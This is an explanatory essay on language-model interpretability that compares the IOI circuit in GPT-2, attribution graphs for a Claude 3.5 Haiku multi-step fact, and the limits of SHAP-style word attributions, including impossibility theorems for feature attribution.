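Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran GPT-2 on an IOI prompt and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, but only along the direct path to a chosen destination, and held the other heads fixed. If the logit difference fell, that path carried information that the model's prediction depended on.

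They also tested what the heads do by simulating each name mover attending only to a particular name and checking whether its output favoured that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

To separate the two signals, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from prompts where one signal or both pointed to the wrong name. The normal logit difference was 3.55. Reversing only the position signal changed it to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. GPT-2 therefore uses both signals, but the position signal matters more.

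Finally, they tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of everything outside it with an average. The remaining heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results and averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. Removing parts of a model therefore requires choosing a baseline, just as removing words does. With this baseline, the circuit explains why GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it expects a name at all.

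*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) supports the main steps using a different method, which breaks the model's activations into features that often have a recognizable meaning. On an IOI prompt and a variant with the names swapped, the method found features that match the name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous-token heads.

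The circuit still has large gaps. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set they found left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original value. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. So a circuit can reproduce the model's performance and still omit parts that matter when other parts fail.

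*Interpretability in the Wild* also doesn't study the small networks between the attention steps, though GPT-2 can't do the task if all of them after the first layer are switched off. The researchers don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The boundary of the circuit is partly a matter of convention, since they chose the backup heads with an arbitrary threshold. The paper's conference abstract describes IOI as a task that requires logical reasoning, and it gives the number of heads as 28 instead of 26.

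Experiments inside a model can mislead as well. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows, partly on IOI, that editing a selected part of the activations can change the output by activating a normally dormant pathway. The edit then has the expected effect even though the model doesn't normally use that part for the task. Masked prompts have the same problem, because a change in the output doesn't show that the model normally relies on what was masked.

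### What removing the names can show

Suppose a user treats the three names in the prompt as features and replaces removed names with "Anna", "Tom" and "Lisa". If GPT-2 continues the full prompt with "Mary", but with "Anna" when "Anna" replaces "Mary", it evidently uses the name in that position. If replacing either occurrence of "John" makes "Mary" less likely, both occurrences matter. These would be real findings, but many mechanisms could produce them.

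Two invented rules each pick a name at random. The repeated-name rule picks from the names that appear only once, and the giver rule picks from the names other than the one before "gave".

| Prompt | Probability of "Mary", repeated-name rule | Probability of "Mary", giver rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | 1 | 1 |
| Mary and John …, Lisa gave | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Mary and Tom …, John gave | 1/3 | 1/2 |
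| Mary and Tom …, Lisa gave | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Any version without "Mary" | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of "Mary"** | **0.56** | **0.67** |
| **Shapley value of each "John"** | **0.22** | **0.17** |

Both rules give "Mary" the highest score and give the two occurrences of "John" smaller scores that equal each other. The exact values differ between the rules, but GPT-2 wouldn't follow either rule perfectly, so a score of 0.6 for "Mary" wouldn't show which one it was using.

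One of the masked prompts distinguishes the rules much better than the scores do. After "When Mary and Tom went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated-name rule gives "John" a probability of 1/3, and the giver rule gives it 0. SHAP has already run this prompt, so the user only has to check the probability of "John", which the scores for "Mary" don't include.

Some other differences don't show up, whichever names fill these three places. A network could avoid "John" by name, or it could avoid the positions where the repeated name appears. The two versions would answer all eight masked prompts identically, along with prompts that have any other names in the same places. Wang and colleagues could show that GPT-2 uses both signals, and in what proportion, only because they changed the signals inside the model.

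The backup heads are a more realistic case of nearly equal outputs. GPT-2's margin in favor of the right name is almost the same with or without its three name movers, though different heads copy the name. If the two versions also have similar outputs on masked prompts, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, SHAP would give them nearly the same scores.

Ferrando and colleagues published attributions on IOI using methods other than SHAP and LIME. They used the largest GPT-2 and explained the difference between the two names' logits. Like Yin and Neubig, they measured the average of 1 divided by the rank of the deciding word, which in IOI is the correct name in the first clause.

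| Method on GPT-2 XL | Average of 1/rank |
|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 1.000 |
| Logit | 1.000 |
| Gradient norm | 0.829 |
| Removing one token | 0.643 |
| Random scores | 0.239 |
| Gradient × input | 0.131 |

"Logit" is a simpler version of ALTI-Logit that assumes each position's vector contains information only about its own token. Both methods scored perfectly, but the test counts only "Mary" as correct. In the circuit Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-2 needs the repetition of "John" to select which name to copy. A method that ranked the second "John" first and "Mary" second would score only 0.5, even though the model relied on that "John".

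The two perfect methods are also poorly suited to finding that word. Like DePass, they can credit "Mary", the name that attention copies, but not "John" for directing attention to "Mary". It's unclear how far this criticism applies to GPT-2 XL, because the circuit comes from the smallest model. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the 355-million-parameter version and already found more complicated behaviour.

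### A step that isn't in the prompt

All the names in an IOI prompt can receive scores, but in other cases an important step involves something the prompt never mentions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied such a case in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

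The model could have reached "Austin" by identifying Texas and then its capital, as a person probably would, or it could have memorized a direct association between "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin". To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, which imitates the small networks inside Claude using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which others on this prompt. One path led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Another led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both routes.

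They checked the result by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged but weakened the features that lead the model to name a capital. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had identified using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas".

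SHAP couldn't give "Texas" a score here because it isn't in the prompt. Shapley values divide the whole effect among the words in the prompt, so the score for "Dallas" would include its influence through Texas as well as through the shortcut. A high score for "Dallas" could come from either route or both.

Other prompts can provide indirect evidence. If the model also answers "Austin" for dozens of small Texan towns, it is less likely to have memorized each pair, but this evidence comes from testing new prompts, not from scoring the words of one. If the model had written "Texas" before answering, a user could score that word's effect on "Austin", but the score would not show whether the model had already been using the same information internally.

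Two models that use different routes could have identical SHAP scores before an edit and still respond to it differently. Suppose Texas moved its capital to Houston, and a developer edited only each model's association between Texas and its capital. A model that always identifies Texas as the state first would now answer the Dallas question with "Houston", while a model that had memorized the shortcut from Dallas to Austin would still say "Austin".

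Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The replacement model is an approximation, so a path in it may not exist in Claude. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so the graphs leave out how attention is computed, which a later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes as a problem. On an IOI prompt, such a graph could show that the model copied "Mary" but would probably not show why it attended to that name. Directing that attention is the main function of the S-inhibition heads.

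### The impossibility theorem

Attributions can be unreliable even when they are used only to infer how inputs affect the output, not the model's internal steps. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

The theorem covers methods that are complete (their scores add up to the total effect) and linear (roughly the additivity axiom). SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

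A complete method's score for a feature doesn't show whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one numerical feature, with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0, and the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. A complete method has to give the feature a score of 1. But the output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and keep rising past the input, or it might rise to 2 when the feature is 1 and then fall, passing through 1 when the feature is 2. Increasing the feature slightly from 2 raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second, but the score is 1 in both.

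Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. They assume that the possible models are varied enough to include some that behave differently near the input but have the same scores, and they show that neural networks easily meet this condition. The result also requires features that are continuous or at least take more than a few values.

The scores can be used to test whether increasing a feature would raise the output. In the worst case, this test returns "yes" at least as often for a model where the correct answer is no as for one where it is yes. The same limit applies to using the scores to detect features that the model ignores near the input, or to advise people what to change to get a different decision.

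The theorem doesn't apply directly to SHAP as it is usually run on GPT-2 prompts, because each word is either present or replaced by an ellipsis and can't be increased slightly. But text has a similar problem, because the score of "Russian" against an ellipsis doesn't determine what would happen if the user wrote "Italian" instead. Integrated gradients on GPT-2 is closer to the theorem's setting because embedding values are continuous.

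"Can do no better than random guessing" also describes the worst case over a class of models, so the scores for GPT-2, a single model, may still be informative in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments used images and tabular data, so they don't show how often the problem occurs with text. The theorem doesn't cover LIME with its usual weights because its scores aren't complete, but they could still be inaccurate.

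The theorem is about a model's behaviour, so it is separate from the argument from equal outputs. Even a method that perfectly described GPT-2's response to every prompt would not show which attention heads produced each response.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. With enough runs, this can do better than more complex attribution methods.

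### Why input effects can be enough

People who write prompts can change the words but usually not the attention heads. To decide which words to change, they need to know how the words affect the output, and knowing the internal mechanism may not help.

Wang and colleagues, for example, inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses of an IOI prompt, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 then gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The average logit difference in favour of "Mary" was 1.23 with the sentence about Mary and 3.64 with the one about John. If the name in the extra sentence is the only feature and "John" is its baseline, "Mary" has an average score of 1.23 − 3.64 = −2.41.

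A user could decide to remove or rewrite the sentence from that number alone. Wang and colleagues tried it because the circuit suggested that repeating "Mary" would confuse the model, but they concede that someone could have found the example without the circuit. They also don't fully understand why it works. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis of ordinary IOI prompts doesn't cover.

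Internal analysis may also fail even when comparing prompts works. Moghadasi and Ghaderi traced many of GPT-2's errors to the words "the keys" by comparing prompts, but switching off the component that seemed responsible didn't fix the errors.

Mindful Modeler goes further, arguing that research on the internal mechanisms of language models "hasn't delivered", especially for users. This is too harsh if the aim is to understand a model, since the Sacramento experiment supports a claim about intermediate steps that no input score could establish. The criticism is more convincing for someone who needs to fix a particular prompt. Mindful Modeler estimates that a set of Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred runs, and the same program works on any prompt. The IOI circuit took a team of researchers and covers one type of sentence in one small model.

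Input scores are also easier to read. Amara and colleagues concentrate on attributions instead of methods such as causal analysis of activations, mainly because a score for each word helps people understand that word's role. This is useful as long as readers take "role" to mean the word's effect on the output. A score of −2.41 for "Mary" means that the name in the extra sentence makes the right answer less likely, which readers can test by changing the name.
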